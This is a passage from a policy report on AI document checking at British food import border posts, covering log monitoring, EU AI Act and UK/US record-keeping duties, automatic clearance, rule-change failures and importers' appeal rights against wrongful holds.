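Logs are also useful for detecting change. The performance of a system can drift because the papers change, the software changes or traders adapt. An authority can begin with one rule, which compares the number of flags with the number it would normally expect. If n is the number of consignments and p the usual share with a flag, the limits are

n × p ± 3 × √(n × p × (1 − p))

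The square root is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count varies by chance. In the illustrative stream, about 333 consignments arrive each day and 5.85% get a flag, so staff would expect about 19 or 20 flags a day. The rule gives an alarm if there are fewer than 7 or more than 32. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a year.

A fault in one document type can go unnoticed in the total number of flags. Suppose 40 loads a week use a certificate template that normally produces two or three flags. After the exporting country redesigns it, the software reads the wrong weight and flags 12 loads. The port expects about 136 flags a week across all documents, with an upper limit of about 170, so ten more don't set off an alarm. If staff apply the rule to that template alone, seven flags are enough to set one off. Checking templates separately causes more false alarms,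 though. With 50 templates of this size, chance would cause one every two or three weeks.

Invented values are harder to detect because they reduce the number of flags. A template with 40 loads a week will have no flags in about 9% of ordinary weeks, so a week without flags is weak evidence of a problem. It helps to count the reports that an invented value replaces, such as those of blank fields. If 0.5% of certificates have an empty seal field, the system should report about 12 a week as blank. If the supplier then updates the LLM and it starts to fill them in, the weekly total of flags falls only from about 136 to 125, well within its limits, but the number of seal fields reported as blank falls to one or none, which is low enough to trigger an alarm.

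Managers can use the same records to spot an officer who accepts every flag. When about 85% of flags are wrong, a careful officer will very rarely accept five in a row, so a run of ten is reason to ask the officer about it. There may be a good explanation, such as a batch of withdrawn certificates from one exporter. Managers should compare officers who draw from the same queue, or give two of them the same files.

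The usual share, p, should come from the trial or another period when staff had checked the results. If a program recalculates p every month, p will shift with any slow decline, which will then never cause an alarm. If the alarm is for a rise in flags, the cause could be a faulty template, a disease outbreak or a new fraud, so staff should first read some of the files. The workshop's abattoir group wanted systems to notify operators when key indicators move outside their normal range, and any material change to the software or its training data to trigger new validation.

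### Which record-keeping laws apply

The EU's AI Act sets detailed logging duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. The main duty, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. Under Article 26, an authority that uses a high-risk system must also assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (European Commission's *Article 26*). The Act doesn't list the data to record, which according to aai-institute depends on the system's purpose and risk assessment.

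AI for ordinary customs checks on goods is not high-risk under the EU AI Act, at least as the European Commission currently reads the law, even if a supplier tells a port that all customs AI is. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 6 covers law enforcement. The Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a page of worked examples, places AI that customs authorities use to assess consignments outside point 6. The Commission reasons that these authorities don't normally count as law enforcement when they check consignments, and that the systems evaluate goods from verifiable data rather than people's characteristics. Recital 59 of the Act, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, similarly excludes AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities from the law enforcement category.

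Point 7 covers migration, asylum and border control, but the examples in the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* concern people rather than goods. Software that sends an unusual vehicle for a technical inspection does not count as risk assessment, but it would if it turned the same data into an alert about a named traveller.

The product-safety route doesn't apply either. It covers AI that is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Those laws deal with products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and food import law isn't among them.

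A port can still come under the high-risk rules by adding AI functions. If police use the software to decide whether a signature is forged, the Commission counts that as evaluating evidence, which is high-risk. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists AI that monitors or evaluates employees as another typical high-risk use. So even if an authority's document checker is outside the high-risk rules, an AI tool that rates officers from the checker's logs would probably fall within them. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A manager who counts overrides in a spreadsheet isn't using AI, so that duty wouldn't apply.

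This reading is not final. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, and Legal 500 still describes them as a draft. The example also names customs authorities, not food or veterinary authorities. The reasoning about goods should apply to both, but a port health service in the EU would be wise to record why it considers its system outside Annex III.

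The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems linked to Annex I products. Systems already in use before those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In October 2026 the standards body published the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, while the others were still in development (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025)).

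The older duty in Article 13 of the Official Controls Regulation matters more for import checks. It requires authorities to keep a written record of every official control, whether or not they use AI. The record must include the control's purpose, methods and outcome, and any action the trader must take. If software read the documents, an entry consisting only of "document check: satisfactory" would give little idea of the method.

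The AI Act doesn't govern a system whose operation and results stay in Great Britain. Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and many of their agencies, so it could cover a tool at the Animal and Plant Health Agency. Councils are encouraged but not required to use it, so Ashford Port Health Authority can choose not to publish. Anyone can request information from the council under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but the council can withhold material that would harm commercial interests if the public interest favours secrecy.

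In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. It also requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A checker that clears food without human review could well count as high-impact. Neither the British standard nor the American inventory requires an agency to publish individual decision records, so a port could satisfy either and still have logs too poor to reconstruct a decision.

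### Where logs fail

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be short for a port. Another country may take a year to discover the theft of a pad of blank certificates, and the port then needs its old records to find every load that used one. Storage costs little, since at five pages a file and 200 kilobytes a page (illustrative figures), Sevington's 30,000 monthly notifications would take up about 30 gigabytes. But the records contain the names of veterinarians, agents and drivers, so the authority needs to justify the period it chooses and set a deletion date.

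Many logs fail because nobody reads them. An alarm sent to a shared mailbox may go unread for weeks, and managers under pressure can easily postpone a review of accepted flags. A named person needs to be responsible for reading the logs and have time to do it. Reading 30 accepted flags and 30 overrides a month would take about 15 hours at the 15 minutes per file assumed earlier.

Officers may see the log as surveillance, with some justification, since it records how long they look at each page. If managers use it for discipline, officers will protect themselves, perhaps by leaving files open to lengthen their viewing times or by no longer raising challenges that the maintenance team might reject. An authority can reduce this risk by replacing names with codes in routine reports, and by agreeing with staff in advance who may look up a name and why. It can't promise complete anonymity, because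 it needs to be able to identify an officer who always agrees with the AI.

Turning these figures into targets is worse, because managers can't rely on them to decide where to look once someone's bonus depends on them. If managers treat few overrides as proof that the software was worth buying, officers learn to accept its results. If they demand the 85% override rate that careful officers would reach, officers can meet it by overriding at random, which would release most of the faulty loads. A target of one minute per review would encourage officers to skip the second page.

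The supplier may control the log or claim that thresholds, model versions and prompts are trade secrets. The AI Act requires an authority to keep only the logs under its control. The contract should therefore give the authority a full copy of the log in a format it can read without the supplier's software, and require notice of every update. The authority can withhold the exact thresholds from the public, since dishonest traders could use them, and still publish its error rates.

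In the illustrative stream, the records of the 10 missed consignments look like those of the 9,405 compliant loads the software cleared. In both cases, the software found nothing, no officer objected and nobody reported a fault. Staff can't tell missed consignments from compliant loads by searching the log until someone discovers a missed one by other means. They can then search for other loads with the same signature, exporter or template.

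## Late rule changes, automatic clearance and ignored holds

Some unlawful loads get through even when the document check makes no mistake. The rule it applied may be out of date, another program may release the load before an officer looks at a flag, or the driver may ignore an instruction to stop for inspection. Britain has had all three problems since the start of 2025. These cases involve ordinary software, staffing and enforcement, and are not evidence about the AI system at Ashford, but an AI document checker depends on the same arrangements.

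### The six-day gap in the German ban

On 10 January 2025, Germany confirmed a case of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, pigs and sheep. Britain banned German products from susceptible animals unless they had undergone an approved treatment. At 17:42 that day, Defra told port health authorities to suspend these imports, and by 21:00 it had written to businesses, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Biosecurity regarding biosecurity at the border* (2025), which summarises a letter of 24 February from the minister, Baroness Hayman.

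The import system, IPAFFS, didn't yet contain the ban. Officials had to go through thousands of commodity codes, the numbers that classify traded goods, and found more than 1,100 that the ban affected. Once they had the list, they updated and tested IPAFFS within six hours, finishing on 16 January, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Biosecurity* (2025), which covers a letter of 21 March. Nearly all the delay therefore came from working out which goods the ban covered.

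The EFRA Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises Defra, found in *UK-EU trade* (2025) that goods within the scope of the ban could still clear the border automatically during those six days. Hayman argued that the order to hold goods by hand was the main control, so the late software update did not delay the ban. She wrote in March that no prohibited goods should have entered during the gap without appropriate action.

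Six weeks later, Middlemiss and Stewart (2025), the UK's chief veterinary officer and the head of the Animal and Plant Health Agency, disclosed in a letter, *Environment, Food & Rural Affairs Committee Inquiry into Animal & Plant Health*, that three consignments had cleared automatically when officers should have detained them. Port health authorities had referred all three to inland local authorities to keep the goods out of wider circulation. The letter does not say whether anyone found the goods.

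Three is a minimum because not every port health authority had replied. In June, Hayman said it was impossible to produce a reliable total. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Biosecurity regarding biosecurity at the border* (2025) explains that some importers had announced loads before 10 January, decided not to send them and never cancelled the notifications, so IPAFFS could show a clearance for a lorry that never left Germany.

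Defra was much quicker when Hungary confirmed a case on 7 March. It ordered manual holds within four hours and updated IPAFFS the same day, reusing the German list of codes. It also switched off automatic clearance on the day it imposed restrictions on Hungary, Slovakia and Austria. An official told MPs in May that Defra was preparing similar lists for the five biggest disease risks, according to the EFRA Committee's *Animal and plant health* (2025). These lists should save days in another outbreak of a listed disease, but they won't help with other diseases or newly discovered contaminants.

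### The Timed Out Decision Contingency Feature

Many of the goods in the German case could leave without an officer's decision because of the Timed Out Decision Contingency Feature (TODCOF). The EFRA Committee describes it as a contingency for exceptional circumstances. When a border control post reaches its inspection capacity, TODCOF can release low-risk and medium-risk consignments from the EU, and low-risk ones from elsewhere, without the standard checks. For medium-risk animal products from the EU, that means nobody checks the documents or inspects the goods.

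Witnesses told the committee that automatic clearance had become routine. Helen Buckingham, a consultant who formerly ran port health services at Felixstowe, said it was largely a "default status". She said Defra sets inspection rates according to risk, but TODCOF then cancels the inspections. This is plausible, since only seven of Felixstowe's 16 posts for official veterinarians were filled. Lucy Manzano, the head of port health at Dover, wrote that Sevington also relied on automatic clearance, and on setting many inspection rates to zero, because its buildings were too small (Beyond the Vote's *correspondence from Lucy Manzano, Head of Public Protection and Port Health* (2025)).

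This evidence is testimony, not measured data, and Manzano was campaigning for Defra to open an unused inspection building at Dover. Only a count of automatic releases could show how common they are. The committee asked Defra to publish one, along with quarterly inspection rates for every port. Beyond the Vote's *UK-EU trade* (2025) reports that the government agreed to improve its data but did not commit to quarterly publication, partly because traders might switch to ports with fewer inspections.

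Hayman replied that the public would expect a government digital service to have such a contingency, and that Defra can configure it to exclude the goods of greatest concern. Another minister, Angela Eagle, said in Defra's *Food* (2025) that automatic clearance applies to lower-risk categories and so has minimal effect on biosecurity controls.

Excluding high-risk goods from automatic clearance is sensible, but it works only if the category is right and someone changes it when the risk changes. Hayman's February letter said that TODCOF does not operate for foot-and-mouth disease, yet Manzano told the committee that German products had cleared through it for at least six days (EFRA Committee's *Animal and plant health* (2025)). Both statements could be true if Hayman was describing the settings after the update. The category also depends on what the trader declares. The committee heard that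 some traders declare goods as low-risk shortly before or after arrival so that they clear automatically.

A timed release would be particularly damaging when combined with a document checker. The checker clears most files in minutes, so the files still waiting at the deadline are mainly those it has flagged. In the running illustrative example, the system flags 585 consignments, 90 of them non-compliant. If officers review only 400 of these before the deadline, in order of arrival, the timer releases the other 185, including about 28 that are non-compliant. The number of non-compliant consignments that get through rises from 10 to about 38, although the checker made no additional mistakes.

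### Lorries that never reached Sevington

When officials at Dover select a lorry for inspection, it has to drive 22 miles to Sevington without an escort. If the consignment doesn't arrive, Defra calls it a "drive-by". *‘Drive-bys’ of disease-risk illegal meat and plant products avoiding border checks revealed* (2026), from the fresh produce trade body FPC, includes the committee's statement on the figures for August and November 2025. Farmers Weekly's *Border control ‘drive-bys’ pose threat to UK livestock* gives figures for November 2024. The last row of the table comes from a parliamentary answer, Defra's *Animal Products* (2026).

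| Period | Did not attend | What Defra counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 40% | Flagged consignments |
| August 2025 | 8% | Flagged consignments |
| November 2025 | 18% | Flagged consignments |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | 28.3% | Vehicles on the manifest |

Three sample months are too few to establish a trend. Defra described the 2024 data as highly provisional and the 2025 data as more robust. It also noted that one lorry often carries several consignments, so 18% of consignments isn't the same as 18% of lorries. For the same reason, the 28.3% doesn't mean attendance got worse after November.

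Non-attendance isn't always an offence either. In its answer, Defra said that the exporter may never have shipped the goods, or that they may have travelled on a lorry with a different registration or entered elsewhere. Ashford Port Health Authority called the committee's figures "somewhat misleading" and said that IPAFFS had given importers incorrect information, according to New Food. Some drivers may therefore have driven past Sevington because nobody had correctly told them to stop.

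Defra has been inconsistent about publishing these figures. In March 2025 it refused to say how many vehicles had failed to attend, saying that disclosure could affect its operations (Defra's *Food and Livestock* (2025)). A year later it allowed MPs to publish the three sample months. In June 2026 it again declined to publish detailed inspection data but gave the 28.3% figure.

The 2025 refusal also argued that goods are not legally cleared for sale until they have attended, but a driver can still deliver them. Ashford follows up absent loads and alerts the local authority at the destination, which it says always takes action. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Ashford Port Health Authority relating to non-attendance of commercial consignments* (2026) reports that Defra told MPs it held no data on the outcomes, so outsiders cannot tell how often the goods turn up.

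If 18% of the 585 flagged consignments in the running example never arrived, 105 would be missing. If absence had nothing to do with compliance, about 16 of the 90 non-compliant consignments would be among them. But a trader who knows a consignment is non-compliant has more reason to keep it away, and the missing 105 could include all 90.

### Making a rule change take effect

Suppose Poland reports bird flu in one region and Britain bans poultry meat from there. A document checker still using yesterday's rules would read the certificate for a consignment of chicken from that region correctly and still clear it.

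Every rule change needs a named owner, with a deputy for nights and weekends. The owner writes down which products and regions the ban covers, when it starts and which treated goods are exempt. The German and Hungarian cases suggest setting separate deadlines, for example one hour to stop the goods and 24 hours to update the software. Middlemiss told MPs that Defra needed a team available at all hours to update its systems, and the government says it now has one.

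The manual block comes first and should be broad. The first two digits of a commodity code put most fresh and frozen meat in one chapter, so an officer can stop Polish meat with a single setting while colleagues work out the details. The block will wrongly hold beef and poultry from unaffected regions, and it will miss chicken soup and ready meals, which have codes in other chapters. Officers have to look out for those products until the full list is ready.

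The block has to override every program that can release a load, including the document checker and any timed release, because even a prompt email asking officers to hold goods does not stop a computer from clearing them. It also has to reopen files already cleared for goods that have not arrived, since a lorry's papers may be approved days before it arrives.

The owner then makes sure the permanent rule replaces the old one everywhere it is stored. With an LLM-based checker, this could include the collection of regulations it searches, the fixed table of products and countries, the inspection rates in IPAFFS and the settings for automatic clearance. If staff update everything except the automatic clearance settings, the checker will flag the chicken but the timer may still release it.

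Before the new rule goes live, the team tests it on made-up consignments close to its limits: chicken from plants just inside and just outside the banned region, a load certified the day before the ban, and a ready meal containing Polish chicken. It also reruns the test set of known bad documents, since a hurried change can break something unrelated. Officers lift the broad block only after the live system has stopped a test consignment. The same owner needs a date for reviewing the ban, because a rule left in the software after the ban ends will cause wrongful holds.

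Retesting takes time, which prolongs the delay for importers whose goods are held under the broad block. This is a reason to prepare lists and test cases before an outbreak. Skipping the retest could replace a known set of wrongful holds with an unknown number of missed consignments.

### Holding or clearing when nobody decides

An authority also has to decide what happens to a consignment when the software crashes or no officer is available. Suppose the document checker fails for half a day with 500 consignments waiting. The table uses the earlier illustrative costs of £50,000 for a missed consignment and £500 for a wrongful hold, or £5,000 if the goods are chilled. It assumes that holding a consignment leads to a check that finds any fault.

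| Goods waiting | Non-compliant | Cost of clearing all | Cost of holding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, ordinary risk | 1% | £250,000 | £247,500 |
| Chilled, ordinary risk | 1% | £250,000 | £2,475,000 |
| Frozen, under a new ban | 20% | £5,000,000 | £200,000 |
| Chilled, under a new ban | 20% | £5,000,000 | £2,000,000 |

Holding ordinary frozen goods costs about as much as clearing them. For ordinary chilled goods, holding costs about ten times as much as clearing, but goods under a new ban are worth holding even if they spoil. A single default for all traffic would therefore be expensive whether the authority chose to hold or to clear.

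The £50,000 figure is far too low for a disease such as foot-and-mouth. Buckingham told MPs that the 2001 outbreak cost Britain £8 billion. At that cost, even a one-in-a-million chance that a load will start an outbreak means an average loss of £8,000, which is more than the assumed cost of holding a chilled load. Few officials could estimate such a small chance, so it is more practical to exclude these goods from automatic clearance.

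A hold also does more damage the longer it lasts. During the German outbreak, Sevington lacked the space to separate German from non-German goods in a mixed load, and a valuable consignment stayed with its driver for 15 days, according to Manzano's letter. Most fresh meat would be worthless by then. A port that holds by default therefore needs refrigerated space, room to split loads and someone on call who can make a decision. Without these, managers will face growing pressure to release everything at once.

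A program that releases consignments when a timer runs out can first refer them to other officers. When half the allowed time has passed, for example, it could alert a senior officer and then offer the file to officers at another port, who can check scanned papers without seeing the goods. If nobody has decided by the deadline, the program could release ordinary chilled goods and alert the local authority at their destination, but it would continue to hold goods under a disease ban. The log should record "released by timer, no check" so that nobody later assumes the consignment passed a check.

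The software must not treat the absence of a reported fault as approval. If it crashes after reading the first page of a certificate, it will have reported no fault without finishing the check. The program that releases consignments should require a "check complete" message and treat a missing message as a failure.

Even a well-designed default can become normal practice if the port is always short-staffed. The authority can set a limit beforehand, for example 1% of consignments released by timer in any month, and require managers to publish the number and explain any breach. The limit has to apply to each shift and product as well as to the monthly total, because a dishonest trader who knows that the port clears goods when it is busy can send a lorry at the busiest time.

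### Confirming that held goods arrive

A hold should stay open until staff at the border control post have matched the goods to it, consignment by consignment, because a lorry can arrive with only four of the five consignments it was carrying. A seal can help show whether someone has opened the trailer on the way. Ashford told the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, that lorries should stay sealed from their origin to the post, but Defra said it knew of no legal requirement for this and did not think commercial seals made vehicles more secure.

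A program should raise an alarm the same day if goods don't arrive. In a pilot for plants, staff followed up consignments that had not reached the post within three hours of landing. The Ecologist's *'Border breaches risk meat disaster'* reports that this reduced non-compliance and improved the data, but does not give the size of the reduction. MPs complained that Defra had not extended the pilot to meat and dairy.

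Staff would first ask the ferry operator whether the lorry boarded and the customs agent whether the goods changed vehicle. If neither explained the absence, staff would alert the destination authority and ask it to report back. They should record an outcome for each case, such as "never shipped", "found and inspected" or "not found". With those records, Defra could have told MPs how many of the 18% were paperwork errors. Follow-up may still fail, because a smuggler can give a false delivery address or unload the meat before anyone starts looking.

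### What to do after an error

When staff discover that the system has wrongly cleared a consignment, they first have to stop it from happening again. Suppose a supplier's update on 1 June makes the LLM fill in seal numbers that were left blank, and an officer notices on 20 June. The authority turns off automatic clearance for the affected certificates and blocks any loads they cover that haven't left yet. It also saves the logs and the current software version, because a quick repair by the supplier could destroy evidence of what went wrong.

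Officers then read those certificates themselves. If 40 arrive a day and each takes 15 minutes, as assumed earlier, this adds ten hours of work a day. An authority that has cut staff since introducing the software may not have enough officers for this, so it needs an agreement with another port or a list of trained people it can call in.

The search for past mistakes should go back to the last time the software passed its tests, not to the day someone noticed the problem. In the running example, the system handles about 333 consignments a day, or roughly 6,660 in 20 days. A program can search the logs for seal numbers that do not appear in the certificate's text. If 0.5% of certificates have a blank seal field, the search will find about 33 files, which officers can read in a little over eight hours. Without the logs, officers would have to reopen all 6,660.

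The German case shows how slow such a search can be when records are scattered. Individual port health authorities held the non-compliance data, and Defra had no central copy. The committee's chair believed the figures in the May letter came from an urgent request on 25 April, 15 weeks after the ban. Notifications that importers had not cancelled also made the search harder, and a record of which lorries arrived would have allowed Defra to exclude those notifications from the count.

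Once staff have identified the consignments, they trace the goods through the importer and the delivery address on the CHED. The local authority there can detain what remains in a cold store and find out where the rest went. Chilled goods come first, because shops may sell them within days. For each load, the authority records how much it recovered and how much people had already eaten or used. A note that the load was referred to the local authority is not enough, because it leaves out what happened to the goods. Parliament learned that the three German consignments had been referred, but not what happened to them afterwards.

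People who find suspect goods inland also need to know whom to tell. Buckingham said that inland authorities had phoned her, a private consultant, about German whey during the six-day gap. Defra replied that nobody had reported it to the department, and her claim remains unverified. A published, staffed phone line might have settled the matter that week.

The repaired software should pass the old tests and new ones based on the error, then run in shadow mode before it clears anything again. If the authority can't explain what caused the error, passing a test on a few examples is weak grounds for switching the software back on.

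### The planned agreement with the EU

The next big rule change at Sevington is likely to come from the common area for food, animal and plant rules that the UK and the EU agreed in May 2025 to work towards. The resulting deal is not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Food Industry Network's *Defra’s slow response on illegal meat imports sparks UK biosecurity warning*. In the April 2026 letter, Baldock also says that Defra proposed to remove all these controls on EU goods by 2027, and warns that Kent would lose hundreds of jobs (Beyond the Vote). The EFRA Committee expects checks to become less frequent in some sectors but doubts that they will disappear. Britain would also form part of the external border of the EU's food market, so goods from non-EU countries would still need checks.

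A document checker would have to stop requiring a health certificate for Polish chicken on the day the requirement ended, because a late change would hold every load and an early one would clear goods that still needed a certificate. The remaining files would come from a different mix of countries, with different certificates and a different base rate, so the authority would have to repeat its trials and reset its thresholds. It may also have to connect the checker to a new import system, because in November 2025 the government had still not said when it would link IPAFFS to the EU's equivalent, TRACES NT.

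## How an importer contests a wrongful hold

When a document checker stops a lawful load, the importer is often the first to know of the mistake, because they have copies of the papers and know what is in the lorry. But only the authority can release the load, so the importer needs an officer to recheck the page before the goods spoil.

### A misread date on a lorry of chilled chicken

Suppose a veterinarian in Poland signs the certificate for a load of chilled chicken by hand on 11 June. The second 1 has a long upstroke, and the software reads the date as 17 June. The lorry left on 12 June, so the system flags the load as signed after departure. An officer who reads Polish certificates every day would probably have read the date correctly. trans.info's *Sevington border checks to use AI as charges are frozen* says that faster screening at Ashford can reveal problems sooner but may leave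 less "human slack" for minor errors.

In this hypothetical example, a lorry carrying chicken worth £40,000 reaches the border control post on 14 June. The chicken has eight days of shelf life left, so it loses about £5,000 in value each day. The waiting lorry and driver cost another £600 a day.

The authority first notifies the customs agent, who compares the notice with the certificate. If the agent sees that the software misread the date, they only have to point to the right place on the page, not submit a new document. An officer who had no part in the hold then looks at the original image, and the official veterinarian at the post releases the load.

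The process takes longer if the veterinarian actually wrote the wrong date. The agent then needs a replacement certificate from Poland, and the authority has to confirm it with the Polish authorities, because a dishonest trader could otherwise use the correction procedure to submit a forgery.

A vague notice can lead an honest importer to take the longer route unnecessarily. If the only reason given is "document discrepancy", the agent may assume that the certificate is wrong and ask for a replacement. All the times and costs below are illustrative.

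| Step | Clear notice | Vague notice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finds out which field is at fault | 0.5 hours | 24 hours |
| Agent replies or obtains a new certificate | 1.5 hours | 48 hours |
| Officer reviews the papers | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Official veterinarian decides | 2 hours | 12 hours |
| Total time | 6 hours | 96 hours |
| Lost value and lorry costs | £1,400 | £22,400 |

Britain's EFRA Committee reports that businesses described replies from Defra and the Animal and Plant Health Agency to urgent queries about held goods as "glacial if not completely non-existent". This evidence comes from trade groups, and the committee gives no average waiting time.

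Agents submit the papers before the lorry arrives, so the authority can often avoid the delay. If it had sent a clear notice on 12 June, the six-hour process would have ended while the chicken was still on the road.

The authority must normally hear the importer before it orders them to destroy a refused load, send it back or have it treated, but it can act first if there is an immediate health risk. The importer pays for storage in the meantime.

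### Appeals in Great Britain and the EU

The importer's legal right to appeal may not begin until after the hold. Article 65 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/625 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Official Controls Regulation, requires an authority that suspects a problem with an import to detain the goods while officers confirm or eliminate the suspicion. The article sets no time limit for the detention.

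Article 7 of the British version of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 lists the decisions an importer can appeal. They include the final decision on a consignment and orders to destroy, return or treat it. They also include detention under Article 137, which appears in *Actions by the competent authorities and penalties* (2020) and gives a general power to investigate suspected breaches. The list omits detention under Article 65, which was written for borders. A lawyer could argue that the two powers overlap, but unless that argument succeeds, the importer of the chicken may have nothing to appeal until the official veterinarian makes a decision.

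The duty to give written reasons has a similar gap. Article 138 of Regulation (EU) 2017/625 requires the authority to explain its action in writing and tell the importer about any right of appeal, including the procedure and time limits. However, the article applies only once a breach is established, and a hold on suspicion comes before that.

An importer in England or Wales has one month to appeal to a magistrates' court after the authority refuses a load. *The Trade in Animals and Related Products (Wales) Regulations 2011* (2011) give this right to anyone "aggrieved" by the decision, and England has the same rule. In the EU, Regulation (EU) 2017/625 leaves appeals to national law, so the time limit depends on the country. That regulation may change, because the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists it among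 the food and farming laws that the EU plans to amend.

An appeal doesn't remove the authority's duty to act promptly against a health risk. If no appeal is available, a company in England or Wales can ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether the authority acted lawfully. The company must apply promptly, and within three months. Judges can hear urgent cases within days, but the fees are high.

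The regulation also gives importers a right to a second expert opinion, but only when the authority has taken a sample or carried out an analysis, test or diagnosis. Another qualified expert then reviews the records at the importer's expense. This right could help if a laboratory had reported salmonella in the chicken, but it doesn't cover a misread date, because nobody has tested anything. An importer who wants the option should ask for it when officers take the sample, since they must then take enough for a second analysis where feasible, or explain that they can't.

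In the next table, the chicken loses value at the same rate as before. The times and fees are again illustrative.

| Route | Time to a result | Importer's cost of using it | Value of the chicken by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review after a clear notice | 6 hours | £100 | £38,750 |
| Review after a vague notice | 4 days | £500 | £20,000 |
| Urgent judicial review | 5 days | £15,000 | £15,000 |
| Magistrates' appeal | 6 weeks | £5,000 | £0 |

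The legal time limits mostly set how soon the importer must act. They don't require the authority to decide while the meat is still fit to sell, so the port has to set that deadline itself.

### The United States and the World Trade Organization

American importers have a clearer right to be heard before a refusal. The US Department of Agriculture inspects most imported meat, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles most other foods, such as fish. The federal statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, gives the owner or recipient of goods sampled by the FDA the right to notice and to introduce testimony. The more detailed rule, published by FindLaw (2025), requires a written or electronic notice that gives the reasons and the place and deadline for the importer's response.

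According to the FDA's *Detention & Hearing*, the importer can send evidence that the goods comply or propose to correct the problem. The usual deadline is ten business days, and an importer who misses it without an extension risks a refusal. The FDA's *Import Refusals* lists missing the deadline as a common reason for refusal. After a refusal, the importer has 90 days to export or destroy the goods. The ten-day limit doesn't make the FDA answer any faster, even if an importer of chilled fish replies on the first day.

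Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, requires members, at a minimum, to give reasons for customs decisions and to provide an administrative or judicial appeal against them. It encourages but does not require members to do the same for other border agencies, which would include a port health authority. If the appeal body takes longer than national law allows, or delays unduly, the importer must be able to take the case further.

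Under Article 5 of the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement, a country may allow a second test after an adverse result on a sample, but doesn't have to. Article 7 is more useful for perishable goods such as chicken, because it requires countries to release them in the shortest possible time under normal circumstances, provided that they meet all regulatory requirements. If there is a significant delay, the importer can ask in writing for the reasons, which the authority must give as far as practicable. But the agreement binds governments, and an importer generally can't enforce it in a national court.

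### Why data protection law rarely helps

EU and UK data protection law gives people rights over automated decisions, but few importers can use them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits more of these decisions, but the person must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

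Only living individuals have these rights, so if the wholesaler is a limited company, it has none of them, even if the hold could bankrupt it. A sole trader who imports in their own name is an individual, but their claim may still fail. The date on a certificate for chicken may not count as the trader's personal data, and the authority can reply that the decision isn't fully automated because an official veterinarian makes it. British law has let ministers make rules for automated document checks since February 2025, but only an official veterinarian can still make the decision on a consignment of meat.

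That reply is weaker if software stopped the lorry and nobody looked at the page. The British safeguards apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and an officer who confirms every flag without reading it may not count as meaningfully involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it.

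The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using high-risk AI systems, but systems that check goods appear to fall outside that category. A company therefore depends mainly on import law and general administrative law. An authority can still choose to offer every importer the four British safeguards, which would be sensible because chicken held wrongly spoils just as quickly whether the importer is a company or a sole trader.

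### The Michigan unemployment cases

People with a right of appeal may be unable to use it in time. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two disagreed. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant had stopped checking when the benefits ended. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud.

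The penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the agency started collecting.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
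|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 computer-only findings. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent, since some findings may have been reversed for lack of evidence. The cases that involved staff may also have differed from the others, so the table doesn't measure how much staff improved the decisions. But even when staff were involved, the agency reversed more than four findings in ten.

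Redress took far longer than the appeal period. Claimants sued in 2015, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court confirmed that they could seek damages. That year the state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in early 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS came into use.

An importer who misses a message can lose the case by default, as people could under MiDAS. The comparison doesn't extend to error rates, because MiDAS didn't check import documents. A notice may arrive on Friday evening after the customs agent has gone home, so a port should confirm that somebody has received it, by phone if necessary, before treating silence as agreement.

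### What a usable notice contains

The notice must give an agent enough detail to find the problem without asking for more. This example is for the chicken consignment, and every detail in it is invented.

| Part of the notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Consignment | TEST-0611, chilled chicken from Poland |
| Field at fault | Date of the veterinarian's signature, read as 17 June |
| Page | Health certificate, page 2, with an image of the date |
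| Rule | The veterinarian must sign before the goods leave |
| Who made the finding | Software; no officer has read the page yet |
| Legal power | Detention on suspicion under Article 65 |
| How to respond | If we misread the date, tell us. If the date is wrong, send a replacement certificate from the issuing authority |
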